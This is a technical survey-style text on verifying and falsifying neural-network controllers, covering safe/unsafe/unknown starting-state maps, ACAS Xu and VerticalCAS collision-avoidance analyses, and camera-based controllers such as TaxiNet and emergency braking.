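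On the five-dimensional car, the program ran out of memory in the ninth round of splitting, so the result is the map after eight rounds. Factors other than dimension affect how complete a map is, since the four-dimensional map is more complete than the three-dimensional one. The method also must recompute its bounds over the entire grid after each round, because a cell's value depends on the cells it can lead to. By contrast, a tool that maps starting states for a fixed controller can analyze each cell separately and many cells in parallel.

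### Summarising a map

A useful summary gives the share of the initial set's volume under each label. In the eight-cell map, 62.5% is safe, 25% is wholly unsafe, and the remaining 12.5% is unsafe if the search found a counterexample there and unknown otherwise. The share that fails is therefore guaranteed to be at least the 25% that is wholly unsafe and at most the 37.5% not proved safe. The true figure is 27.5%. With four cells, the bounds were 25% and 100%.

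Counting cells instead of volume can mislead, because difficult regions end up with many small cells. Clavière and colleagues correct for this. If K₀ is the number of original cells and n_d the number proved safe after d rounds of splitting into eight, the percentage proved is

c = (100 / K₀) × (n₀ + n₁/8 + n₂/64)

Suppose a tool proves 80 of 100 equal-sized cells safe, splits each of the other 20 into 8 equal pieces, and proves 100 of those 160 pieces safe. It has then proved 92.5% of the starting region safe (80 + 100/8 = 92.5 of the original 100 cells), but only 75% of the final cells (180 of 240).

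The share of the initial set's volume that is proved safe can differ from the probability of starting in a cell proved safe. If 95% of the set is proved safe but a car usually starts in the unknown 5%, the proof does not cover most of its runs. An engineer can also raise the proved share by enlarging the initial set with easy cases, so the percentage means little without the exact initial set. The summary should also name the model, the specification, the tool and its time limit.

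The number of counterexamples is a poor measure of how much of the initial set fails. A falsifier can find a thousand violations in one tiny failing region, or stop after finding a single violation in a large one. The count is useful when reported with the search budget and the number of cells that contain a counterexample.

The unknown volume is also best reported separately, because adding it to the failures would overstate how often the controller fails, and adding it to the safe volume would count cells as safe without proof. Treating unknown cells as unsafe is still a sensible precaution when deciding when to trust the controller. Clavière and colleagues suggest a monitor that switches to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in an unproved cell.

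### Why a plot of sampled points is not a map

Engineers often simulate a grid of starting states and colour each green if its trajectory is safe and red if it fails. The result can look like a map of cells, especially if the plotting program fills the space between the points.

For the one-neuron controller, suppose an engineer simulates the centre of each of the four cells, then colours the whole cell red if the centre fails and green if it is safe. Only the centre at −0.375 fails, so the plot shows one red cell and three green ones. However, a tenth of the green cell [−0.25, 0] fails. With eight cells, the centre of [−0.25, −0.125] is also safe, so this cell is green although a fifth of it fails. Every simulation was correct, but the engineer guessed that the rest of each cell behaves like its centre. Sampling can support statistical labels, which a later section covers.

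Simulations are still a good way to check a finished map, because a single failure from a cell proved safe would reveal an error in the program or the proof. Tabbara and colleagues computed a map of 1.7 million cells for the simple car and proved that the car can avoid the obstacle from 973,616 of them. They then simulated one random starting state from each of these cells for 1,000 steps, using the control actions their method had chosen, and none reached the obstacle.

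## Safe and unsafe encounters in aircraft collision avoidance

Several research groups have used different methods to analyse the same controllers from ACAS X, a family of systems that advise aircraft how to avoid mid-air collisions. This makes the controllers a good test of what an engineer can learn from a map of starting states. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, gives turn advisories. Its developers computed the best advisory for each encounter in advance and stored the results in lookup tables of more than 2 GB, too large for older aircraft computers. Researchers then trained 45 neural networks to approximate the tables in about 3 MB.

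### The ACAS Xu networks

Engineers call the aircraft that carries the system the ownship and the other aircraft the intruder. Once a second, a network reads five numbers: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading relative to the ownship, and the two speeds. The network gives a score to each of five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score:

| Advisory | Turn rate |
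|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | None |
| Weak left or weak right | 1.5 degrees per second |
| Strong left or strong right | 3 degrees per second |

There is one network for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 s). This time is zero for two aircraft at the same altitude, so only five networks matter. A near mid-air collision occurs when the aircraft have no vertical separation and are less than 500 ft apart horizontally.

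Each network has 300 neurons. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes them as a benchmark, with ten properties and 186 problems. One property is that the network orders a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Such a property covers only one network's response to a single reading, so it doesn't rule out a collision. The turn may come too late, or a later advisory may undo it.

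The networks approximate an early prototype. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) likewise describes two related sets of networks, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, as open-source proofs of concept. A failure of these networks is therefore not evidence of a fault in the systems that aircraft carry.

### Proving encounters safe from 8,000 ft

Clavière and colleagues considered two aircraft at the same altitude, with the ownship flying at 700 ft/s and the intruder at 600 ft/s. The encounter starts when the intruder comes within 8,000 ft, the assumed range of the ownship's sensors, and ends when it leaves that range. The intruder flies straight on, and the previous advisory is "clear of conflict".

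A starting state is a point on a circle around the ownship and a heading that leads into the circle. Clavière's team cut the circle into 629 arcs of 80 ft and the headings into 316 ranges of 0.01 radians, which gives 198,764 cells. They could not have used a single box for the whole initial set, because a box around the circle also contains its centre, where the aircraft have already collided.

For each cell, the program repeats three steps for every second of flight, up to 20 s:

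1. Validated simulation encloses every position and heading the aircraft could have during that second. The program divides the second into ten shorter steps to keep the enclosure tight.
2. Abstract interpretation, which means computing with ranges instead of single numbers, gives a lowest and highest possible value for each of the network's five scores.
3. The program keeps every advisory that could have the lowest score and follows each one separately.

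For example, if the score for "weak left" lies between 1 and 3 and the score for "strong left" between 2 and 4, either could be lower, so the program follows both. It can drop an advisory whose score lies between 5 and 6.

With five advisories and 20 seconds, there could be 5²⁰ branches, or about 95 trillion. The program therefore keeps at most five boxes. When there are more, it merges the closest two that share an advisory. The merged box also contains states that were in neither original box, which makes the proof harder.

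The analysis took about 12 days on a machine with 24 processor cores and proved 90.3% of the initial set safe. The other 9.7%, equivalent to about 19,300 of the original cells, was still unproved after two rounds of splitting. The proved share was 85% to 100% for most approach directions, but about 75% for intruders approaching from the front left or front right. Clavière and colleagues suggest that these encounters are more critical than head-on ones.

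That may be true, but the enclosures may also just be looser there. The program never searched for collisions, so we can't tell which explanation is right. For this reason, Clavière and colleagues suggest future work on a falsification strategy that would search for unsafe trajectories where the proof fails.

There is also a question about the model. In slides from November 2020, Clavière and colleagues give these equations of motion:

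x′ = −v_int sin ψ

y′ = v_int cos ψ − v_own

ψ′ = −u

Here x and y are the intruder's position to the right of the ownship and ahead of it, ψ is the intruder's relative heading, and u is the ownship's turn rate. When the ownship turns, the intruder's position relative to its nose also rotates, which adds uy to the first equation and −ux to the second. The printed equations omit these terms, which can reach 419 ft/s in a strong turn when the aircraft are 8,000 ft apart. If the program used the equations as printed, the 90.3% applies to motion that differs from that of real aircraft.

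### Working backwards from collisions

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, work backward from collisions to find which encounters could lead to them. They cover the networks' whole operating range, with ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 ft/s and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200 ft/s. In every encounter, the aircraft start more than 60,760 ft apart, just outside the distance at which the system becomes active.

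The other assumptions favour the controller. The sensors are perfect, the ownship follows each advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. A failure under these conditions cannot be caused by sensor noise or pilot delay.

The analysis checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 2,400 ft/s cross the 1,000-ft-wide collision zone in 0.42 s, so the analysis could miss a collision that happens between checks.

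Bak and Tran also change the controller so that it rounds the positions, speeds and heading to a grid before passing them to a network. The network then has finitely many possible inputs, so they can run it on each one instead of analyzing its layers. This works for networks of any size, as long as they have few input variables.

The program divides all the collision states into cells and handles each cell as follows:

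1. Assume a last advisory, for example "strong right", and compute where the aircraft were one second earlier.
2. Assume an advisory before that one, which determines the network that was in use.
3. Run this network on every rounded state in the earlier set. Discard the states for which it does not output "strong right", since they could not have led to this collision.
4. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart in one of the remaining states, report a failure of the rounded system.
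5. Otherwise, go back another second from the remaining states. If none remain for any choice of advisories, no encounter leads to this cell.

Step 1 introduces no approximation error. During a turn at a constant rate, the positions and velocities follow linear equations, so multiplying by a single matrix reverses one second of flight.

The first grid had a spacing of 500 ft for position, 100 ft/s for speed and 1.5 degrees for heading. This gave 4 position cells, 11 ownship speeds, 12 intruder speeds and 240 headings. With five possible last advisories, and either a constant or a changing vertical separation, there were 1,267,200 cases to check.

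On a server with 128 virtual processors, the program usually found a failure of the rounded system in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then simulated the original networks from the same starting states, without rounding, and the aircraft collided again.

### A turn into the intruder's path

In one of these collisions, the system itself causes the accident. The ownship flies at 114 ft/s, and an intruder approaches from behind and to the left at 1,100 ft/s. If both had flown straight on, they would have passed about 4,260 ft apart, with the intruder on the right. The networks instead turn the ownship to the right:

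| Time (s) | Distance (ft) | Advisory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61,462 | Clear of conflict |
| 7 | 54,540 | Weak right |
| 54 | 7,604 | Strong right |
| 58 | 3,418 | Weak right |
| 60 | 1,299 | Strong right |
| 61 | 254 | Near mid-air collision |

By then the ownship has turned 88.5 degrees. The final distance is 246 ft below the limit. Rounding errors are far too small to explain this gap, and the linear equations leave no integration error, so the violation is real in the model.

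Many of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for fast ownships only. For ownship speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, with a grid of 250 ft, 50 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, they proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes after checking 3.7 million cases. For speeds from 950 to 1,000 ft/s, the proof failed. They refined the grid until they found a collision under the original networks, with the ownship at 964.1 ft/s.

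Restricting the intruder's speed did not remove the failures either. In one failure, the intruder flies at only 390.1 ft/s and the encounter lasts 159 s. Shortly before the collision, the advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong right" just as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship. The network's angle input then jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the aircraft have hardly moved relative to each other. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause, which gives the developers something specific to fix.

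### What refining the grid guarantees

Bak and Tran prove that their method is complete, meaning that repeatedly halving the grid spacings will eventually either prove the rounded system safe or find a failure of the original networks.

The proof is simplest when the failure is robust, meaning that all starting states in a small ball receive the same advisories and end in a collision. Each second of flight is an invertible linear map, so the whole flight is too, and it maps the ball to an ellipsoid of collision states with nonzero volume. Once the grid is fine enough, an entire cell fits inside this ellipsoid. Tracing the same advisories backwards from any point in the cell leads to a starting state in the ball, from which the original networks fail.

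If the failure isn't robust, the refinement still ends in theory, because the networks use 32-bit numbers and so have finitely many possible inputs, but in practice it could take far too long.

The theorem does not guarantee that the original networks are safe if the rounded system is. The program runs each network only at the grid points, so it can prove the rounded system safe and still miss a bad advisory that the original network gives only between those points, which could cause a collision.

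An engineer can avoid this gap by building the rounding into the aircraft's software, so that the proof applies to the controller that flies. Bak and Tran suggest this could help with certification, since the rounded controller behaves like a large lookup table. They expect rounding to make the controller perform slightly worse in most cases.

### How random simulation compares

Before this analysis, other researchers simulated 1.5 million encounters with these networks, including sensor noise and realistic manoeuvres, and estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about 1 in 10,000. Bak and Tran point out that this estimate doesn't show whether the noise or the controller caused a collision. Developers also often compare the number of collisions with and without the system, but a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

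To compare the methods directly, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations under their own assumptions, once for aircraft at the same altitude and once for a changing vertical separation:

| | Same altitude | Changing vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Simulations per collision | About 88,000 | About 21 million |
| Fastest ownship in a simulated collision | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
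| Fastest ownship in a collision found backwards | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

When the aircraft are at the same altitude, a falsifier limited to 1,500 random simulations would have a 98% chance of missing every collision. If their vertical separation changes, that chance would be about 93% even with 1.5 million simulations.

The results for fast ownships are a stronger warning. None of the approximately 102 million same-altitude simulations with an ownship faster than 452.3 ft/s ended in a collision, so an engineer could easily have concluded that such encounters were safe. A search guided by robustness might have done better, but Bak and Tran did not test one.

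The backward analysis was also faster than an earlier forward analysis of HorizontalCAS, a simpler system with smaller networks. The forward analysis took 227 processor-hours for one pair of fixed speeds. With the same speeds and the ACAS Xu networks, the backward analysis proved the rounded system safe in 60.6 s, using at most 2.2 processor-hours. The two results are not equivalent, because the forward analysis did not need to round the networks' inputs.

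### A small map of the vertical benchmark

The 2026 neural-controller competition includes a benchmark based on VerticalCAS, which gives the pilot advisories to climb or descend. The benchmark has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network has five hidden layers of 20 neurons and takes as input the intruder's relative altitude, the ownship's climb rate and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

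The ownship starts 129 to 133 ft above the intruder and is descending at one of four rates. At each of the next ten one-second steps, the altitude difference must be more than 100 ft.

An advisory leaves the pilot a choice of accelerations. After "do not descend", for example, the pilot may accelerate upwards at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is the acceleration of gravity. Some tools cannot handle all these choices efficiently, so the benchmark permits two simpler rules. The pilot always chooses the middle acceleration under the "middle" rule, and the one that brings the aircraft closer together under the "worst" rule.

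Sasaki and colleagues report the same results for CORA and CROWN-Reach in all eight cases:

| Starting climb rate (ft/s) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | Safe | Safe |
| −22.5 | Safe | Unsafe |
| −25.5 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| −28.5 | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Every case took less than 0.4 s. JuliaReach ran only the four "middle" cases, and its results matched those of the other two tools. For its proofs, CROWN-Reach checked at every step that all the states in the enclosure receive the same advisory, so it had no branches to follow.

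This map has no unknown cells, but it covers only the two fixed rules. In the full benchmark, a cell is safe only if the requirement holds for every possible sequence of pilot choices, and there may be up to 3¹⁰ (59,049) of these. A violation under either fixed rule is also a violation in the full benchmark, because the pilot can make the same choices there. The three faster descents are therefore unsafe in the full benchmark too.

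The slowest descent is safe under both rules but remains unknown, because the "worst" rule looks only one second ahead. A different acceleration now could lead to a later advisory that brings the aircraft closer together than they ever get under that rule.

#### What a violation means here

At the fastest descent, no controller could meet the requirement. Without correction, the ownship would descend 57 ft in two seconds. The strongest upward acceleration in the benchmark, g/3, reduces this to 35.5 ft. Even if the ownship starts 133 ft above the intruder, it ends only 97.5 ft above it. Every starting state in this cell is therefore unsafe, and retraining the networks would not help.

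The same calculation for 25.5 ft/s shows that a violation is unavoidable only if the ownship starts less than about 129.5 ft above the intruder. An immediate full-strength climb would avoid a violation from any other starting height in the range.

Any violation in this benchmark happens before the aircraft could collide. They start 25 s away from losing horizontal separation, and the requirement covers only the first 10 s, so they still have at least 15 s to change altitude.

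### Proofs without a time limit

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) proves safety for an unlimited time. Its method, VerSAILLE, starts from a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state. Someone must already have proved that any controller obeying the envelope stays safe forever. This proof uses an invariant, a set of safe states that the system never leaves as long as the controller takes only permitted actions.

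VerSAILLE turns the envelope into a condition on the network alone. The network must choose a permitted action in every state of the invariant. If it does, every step that starts in the invariant also ends in it, so VerSAILLE doesn't have to compute reachable sets, whose errors would grow over time.

Teuber and colleagues illustrate this with a car that follows another. Suppose the car is 10 m behind the one in front, is closing at 40 m/s, and can brake at 100 m/s². It needs 40² / (2 × 100) = 8 m to match the other car's speed, so the state is in the invariant. If it coasts for 0.1 s until the next decision, the gap shrinks to 6 m, less than the 8 m it needs. Coasting in this state is therefore outside the envelope, and a network that coasted here would fail the check.

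Conditions like this one contain squares and products, whereas most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. A second method, Mosaic, bridges this gap:

1. It adds linear approximations of the nonlinear constraints.
2. It divides the network's input space into separate regions and gives an existing verifier a linear problem for each.
3. If the verifier reports a possible violation, Mosaic takes the surrounding region in which the network is exactly linear. It then checks the original nonlinear condition there.

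The last step removes false alarms caused by the approximation. Mosaic is therefore complete for this condition, meaning that with enough time it either proves that the network satisfies the condition or finds a real violation.

Teuber and colleagues applied both methods to a larger version of VerticalCAS, whose networks have six hidden layers of 45 neurons. They used an envelope that other researchers had proved safe for ACAS X. In this envelope, the intruder flies level within 8,000 ft of the ownship's altitude, and the aircraft are between 6 and 40 s from a possible collision.

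| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Time to first (h) | Total time (h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | None | – | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | Safe | None | – | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 49,428 | 0.04 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 34,658 | 0.08 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,360 | 0.97 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 11,323 | 0.36 | 4.89 |
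| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,259 | 1.39 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 7,846 | 0.53 | 4.45 |

For the first network, the linear approximation alone would have produced false alarms, so the proof needed the exact check. In one unsafe scenario, the pilot has been told to climb when the network suddenly outputs an instruction to descend, which leads to a near mid-air collision six seconds later.

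The two safety results cover only encounters that start in the invariant, and they leave out "clear of conflict" advisories. Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples for both networks when the intruder was also climbing or descending.

The region counts, like counts of counterexamples, do not measure the failing volume, because the regions follow the network's linear pieces, which can be large or tiny.

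### What "unsafe" and "unknown" mean in each analysis

The labels in these four analyses make different claims:

| Analysis | "Safe" | "Unsafe" | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clavière and colleagues | No collision at any moment until the intruder leaves sensor range | Not used | Every cell without a proof |
| Bak and Tran | The rounded system has no collision at whole seconds | The original networks collide in simulation | The original networks, where only the rounded system is proved safe |
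| Vertical benchmark | The altitude difference stays above 100 ft for ten steps under one pilot rule | A trajectory breaks this limit | Other pilot choices |
| Teuber and colleagues | No collision at any time from the invariant, leaving out "clear of conflict" | The network gives an advisory that the envelope forbids | Whether each forbidden advisory leads to a collision |

The last row needs careful interpretation because disobeying the envelope does not always cause a collision. Obeying it guarantees safety, but if the controller disobeys it, a later advisory may correct the mistake. Some states in the invariant may also never occur in a real encounter. Teuber and colleagues simulated several examples that did end in near mid-air collisions, but each of the other regions would need a similar simulation to confirm it.

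They also criticise the rounding because it means Bak and Tran analyse a substitute for the real controller. This objection applies to the safety proofs unless the aircraft uses the rounded controller, but not to the collisions, which Bak and Tran reproduced with the original networks.

Those collisions do not show whether the unknown cells in the map by Clavière and colleagues are safe. None of the published traces uses the map's pair of speeds, and the encounters start at a different distance. In an encounter that begins more than 60,760 ft away, the system has usually ordered turns long before the intruder comes within 8,000 ft. The map assumes that the previous advisory at 8,000 ft was "clear of conflict", which may never happen in such an encounter.

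The backward method could still search those cells if an engineer fixed the speeds at 700 and 600 ft/s and changed the starting distance to 8,000 ft. The method took only about a minute for another pair of fixed speeds.

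## Controllers that see through a camera

Many controllers receive a camera image instead of numbers for position and speed. A verification tool cannot treat every pixel as an input and divide the resulting space into cells, because there would be too many cells to check. Dreossi and colleagues calculate that there are 256^1,800,000 possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, a number with about 4.3 million digits. Even for a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels, halving each pixel's range gives 2¹²⁸ cells, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

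Nearly all of these images are noise that no camera would record, so a useful proof would cover only the realistic ones, but nobody knows how to define that set mathematically. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of requiring a network to recognise every image of a car 5 m ahead. Such an image depends on the distance, but also on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road. No equation turns the state of the system into an image, so a reachability tool cannot compute this step of the loop.

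### Compositional falsification

Dreossi and colleagues start by leaving the images out. Their method, compositional falsification, is for systems with a classifier, a network that gives each image a label such as "car" or "no car". It works as follows:

1. Replace the classifier with one that is always right. Use Breach to find the set U⁺ of starting conditions from which the system meets its specification.
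2. Replace the classifier with one that is always wrong, and find the corresponding set U⁻.
3. Compute the region of uncertainty, which contains the conditions in U⁺ that are not in U⁻.
4. Search for misclassified images that match conditions in this region.
5. Simulate the complete system, with the real classifier, on those images and conditions. If the specification fails, the result is a counterexample. Otherwise, update the region and return to step 4.

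The first two steps involve only a few variables, such as speed and distance, and divide the starting conditions into three parts:

| With a perfect classifier | With an always-wrong classifier | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | The classifier's errors seem not to matter |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | A better classifier would not help |
| Safe | Unsafe | The result depends on the classifier |

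Only the last part goes to the image analysis. In principle, a condition could also be unsafe with a perfect classifier but safe with one that makes mistakes, for example when a false alarm makes a car brake in time. The algorithm reports every condition that fails with the perfect classifier as a counterexample, so those conditions are worth simulating again with the real classifier.

### The emergency braking study

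Dreossi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that approaches a stationary car. The map's axes are the starting speed, from 0 to 40 mph, and the starting distance, from 0 to 60 m. The specification requires the distance between the cars to always stay above zero. Radar measures distances up to 30 m, and beyond that the system relies on a camera and a classifier to warn of an obstacle. The classifier can therefore affect the result only if the car starts more than 30 m away.

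For the image analysis, a program places a car on a picture of a desert road. It varies only the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness, each set by a number between 0 and 1. This reduces 1.8 million dimensions to three.

The team sampled 1,000 pictures using a lattice sequence, which covers the space more evenly than random points. With m points in total, the i-th point is

(i/m, {iα₁}, {iα₂})

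where α₁ and α₂ are irrational numbers and the curly brackets mean "keep only the part after the decimal point". If α₁ is √2, for example, the second coordinate of the first three points is 0.414, 0.828 and 0.243.

They tested two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3. Inception-v3 recognised the car in more pictures than AlexNet, which often missed cars in the middle of the road but did better when the car was in a lane. They then interpolated between the samples to predict the labels of other pictures. On 300 random pictures, these predictions disagreed with AlexNet on 8.7% and with Inception-v3 on 17.3%, so interpolation can guide the search for failures but cannot replace the network.

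These are some of the simulations of the complete system with AlexNet:

| Speed (mph) | Distance (m) | Sideways position of the car ahead | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 0.5 | −24.60 |
| 27 | 45 | 0.5 | −23.86 |
| 27 | 45 | 1.0 | 9.09 |
| 31 | 56 | 0.5 | −24.38 |
| 31 | 56 | 0.0 | 12.41 |

The robustness is the smallest distance between the cars. A value of −24.60 means the simulated car drove 24.6 m past the point of collision. In two of the cases, the team moved the lead car from the middle of the road to one side, where they expected AlexNet to recognise it, and the cars no longer collided.

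Some misclassifications were harmless. For example, starting at 28 mph and 50 m away, the car still stopped with 9.93 m to spare. The sampling also found an isolated error by Inception-v3, but the car in that picture was 4.88 m away, a distance at which the system uses radar.

Each of these tests combines a starting condition with a single picture, but a real camera takes new pictures as the car approaches. In a second study, the team used a driving simulator whose on-board camera sends images to the network throughout the run. The network had to detect cows on the road and was 95% accurate on validation images. Most of the misclassified scenes that the image analysis had found led to a collision.

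### Is an always-wrong classifier the worst case?

Breach finds U⁺ and U⁻ by simulating samples, so the "safe" part of the map is not proved safe. If that part contains failures, the image analysis would never examine them. Dreossi and colleagues suggest using a sound verifier for both runs instead. A proof for the whole system would also need the image analysis to cover the entire region of uncertainty.

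Even with proofs for both extremes, a classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong could still cause a failure. This is unlikely in the braking study because the obstacle is always there. An always-wrong classifier therefore never gives a warning, and an occasional correct warning should only make the car brake earlier.

In other systems, a mixture of correct and incorrect labels can be worse than either extreme. Suppose a sign directs a car to the right around a barrier, but the road is open on both sides. The barrier extends 1 m to each side of the car's path. In each of the four steps before it reaches the barrier, the car moves half a metre sideways in the direction the classifier reports. A perfect classifier takes it 2 m to the right and an always-wrong one takes it 2 m to the left, so the car misses the barrier in both cases. If the classifier is correct twice and wrong twice,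 the car ends up in the middle and hits the barrier. Compositional falsification would count this starting condition as safe.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a method that avoids this problem. The method first checks the system with perfect perception, then computes the weakest assumption, the least restrictive condition on the network's outputs that still guarantees safety. For the barrier, the condition would be that all four labels agree. A monitor can then check this condition while the system runs. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) instead uses the network's measured error rates to calculate the probability that an aircraft taxiing system will fail.

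### Searching for failures of TaxiNet

That taxiing system is based on TaxiNet, an experimental network from Boeing. A camera on the aircraft's right wing photographs the runway, and TaxiNet uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, the angle between its heading and the centreline. A hand-written controller uses these two estimates to steer.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet in the flight simulator X-Plane. They used VerifAI to vary six quantities:

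- the starting position across the runway, up to 8 m from the centreline
- the starting position along the runway, up to 2,000 m
- the starting heading, up to 30 degrees off
- the time of day, from 6 am to 6 pm
- the type of cloud, with six options
- the amount of rain

Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Since many runs started farther away, the team gave the aircraft 10 seconds to come within 1.5 m and required it to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. They chose the ranges so that this was always possible.

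Failures were so common that random sampling was enough to find them. The aircraft met the requirement in only 55.2% of about 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

To find the causes, the team plotted the robustness against each variable. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning and failed about 1,450 m along the runway, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. More surprisingly, it did badly on clear afternoons. The aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and is much fainter under clouds. When the team switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared, which confirmed that the shadow was the cause.

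They also re-ran the counterexamples with the aircraft's true position in place of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so all the failures came from the network. Compositional falsification uses the same idea when it runs the system with a perfect classifier, but it does so before the search.

The team then retrained the network from scratch three times, with as many images as Boeing had used:

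| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random samples of the six variables | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread samples | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining with a wide variety of images removed the problems with light and clouds but only reduced the one at the intersection, where the aircraft still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. Performance on the rest of the runway got worse. Adding images of failures to an existing training set was less successful. Adding 20% more images from the intersection to the set of random samples lowered the success rate from 82% to 73%, whereas adding 20% more random images raised it to 85%.

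Fremont and colleagues say a 14% failure rate is clearly too high for a safety-critical system. The percentages depend on how the team sampled the conditions.

### Proving safety with generated images

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, tried to prove a controller safe on a similar taxiing task. They replaced the camera with a generator, a neural network trained to produce a runway image for a given position and heading. The generator also takes two latent variables, extra inputs that represent differences between images of the same state, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible.

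The generator's output is the control network's input, so the two can be joined into a single network. Its inputs are the position p, the heading error θ and the two latent variables, and its outputs are the estimates p̂ and θ̂. The steering angle is then

φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂

A verification tool can now analyse four input numbers instead of 128 pixels. Katz and colleagues divided positions up to 11 m from the centreline and headings up to 30 degrees off into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. Their method has three steps:

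1. For each cell, compute bounds on the steering angle for every state in the cell and every permitted value of the latent variables.
2. Use the equations of motion to find a box that contains every possible next state, and list the cells it overlaps.
3. Mark every cell beyond the runway's edge, 10 m from the centreline. Then mark every cell that could lead to a marked one, and repeat until nothing changes.

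An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell can never leave the runway. The proof covers starting positions across the whole width of the runway if the heading error is reasonably small. The inconclusive cells on the runway are near its edges, with the aircraft pointing outwards. Katz and colleagues also proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

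The proof assumes that the controller reads a new image once a second. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) reports a similar analysis that found 90% of the cells safe at this rate, 76% at ten images a second and none at a hundred. The percentage drops because errors build up in the analysis, not because the controller steers worse.

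The guarantee covers only images the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 images from a single 200 m stretch of runway and left other weather and times of day to future work. They also limited the latent variables to between −0.8 and 0.8, because the generator often produced flawed images near the ends of the full range of −1 to 1.

To test the generator, they used a verification tool to find the closest image it could produce to each training image. Even the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. This shows that the generator reproduces its training images well, but not that it covers conditions missing from them.

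### What the search and the proof showed about taxiing

The two results look contradictory, since one team found many failures and the other proved most starting states safe. But they studied different networks under different conditions:

| | Fremont and colleagues | Katz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Boeing's TaxiNet | A much smaller network that reads 8 × 16 grey images |
| Source of images | Flight simulator, with varied light and weather | Generator trained on one stretch of runway |
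| Requirement | Within 1.5 m of the centreline after 10 s | Never more than 10 m from the centreline |
| Result | Failures in 44.8% of runs, with causes | Proof for most cells, with no time limit |

The search showed that TaxiNet fails in conditions that occur every day, such as early morning light, and gave engineers specific failures to fix. The proof covers every sequence of generated images, but an aircraft's shadow or an intersection could still cause a failure if the generator can't produce images of it.

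In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) searched for failures of the small network that Katz and colleagues set out to verify, which allows a closer comparison, although the steering formula was different. In 400 ordinary simulations, the aircraft was never more than about 1 m from the centreline after 20 seconds. They then let the search change every pixel slightly. For each image, a verification tool found the change that would alter the steering most, and a tree search chose whether to push the aircraft left or right.

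With pixel values from 0 to 1, changes of at most 0.028 were enough to steer an aircraft that started near the centre off the runway within 26 steps. The search found no failure when changes were limited to 0.027. The failures it found do not contradict the proof, because the generator probably cannot produce the altered images.

Katz and colleagues suggest that the cells near the runway's edges are inconclusive because the aircraft has too little time to turn there. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, tested this kind of explanation on a larger taxiing network that reads full-colour images. They computed an approximate map of the failing states from about a million simulator images, once with the network and once with perfect position estimates. With the network, the aircraft also failed from many states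 near the edges that were safe with perfect estimates, so the lack of time to turn explains only some of the failures, at least for that network. When the aircraft is near the edge and pointing outwards, little of the runway is in the picture, and the network's estimates are poor.

### Search and proof on the same braking system

Cai and colleagues combined simulation and proof on a single system, an emergency brake with a generator in place of the camera. They divided distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells and simulated 5,000 random starting states in each. They then tried to prove the safety of the cells where no simulation ended in a collision. They joined up to three control steps into one large network to reduce the error in the analysis. They could not prove any cell safe when they analysed one step at a time.

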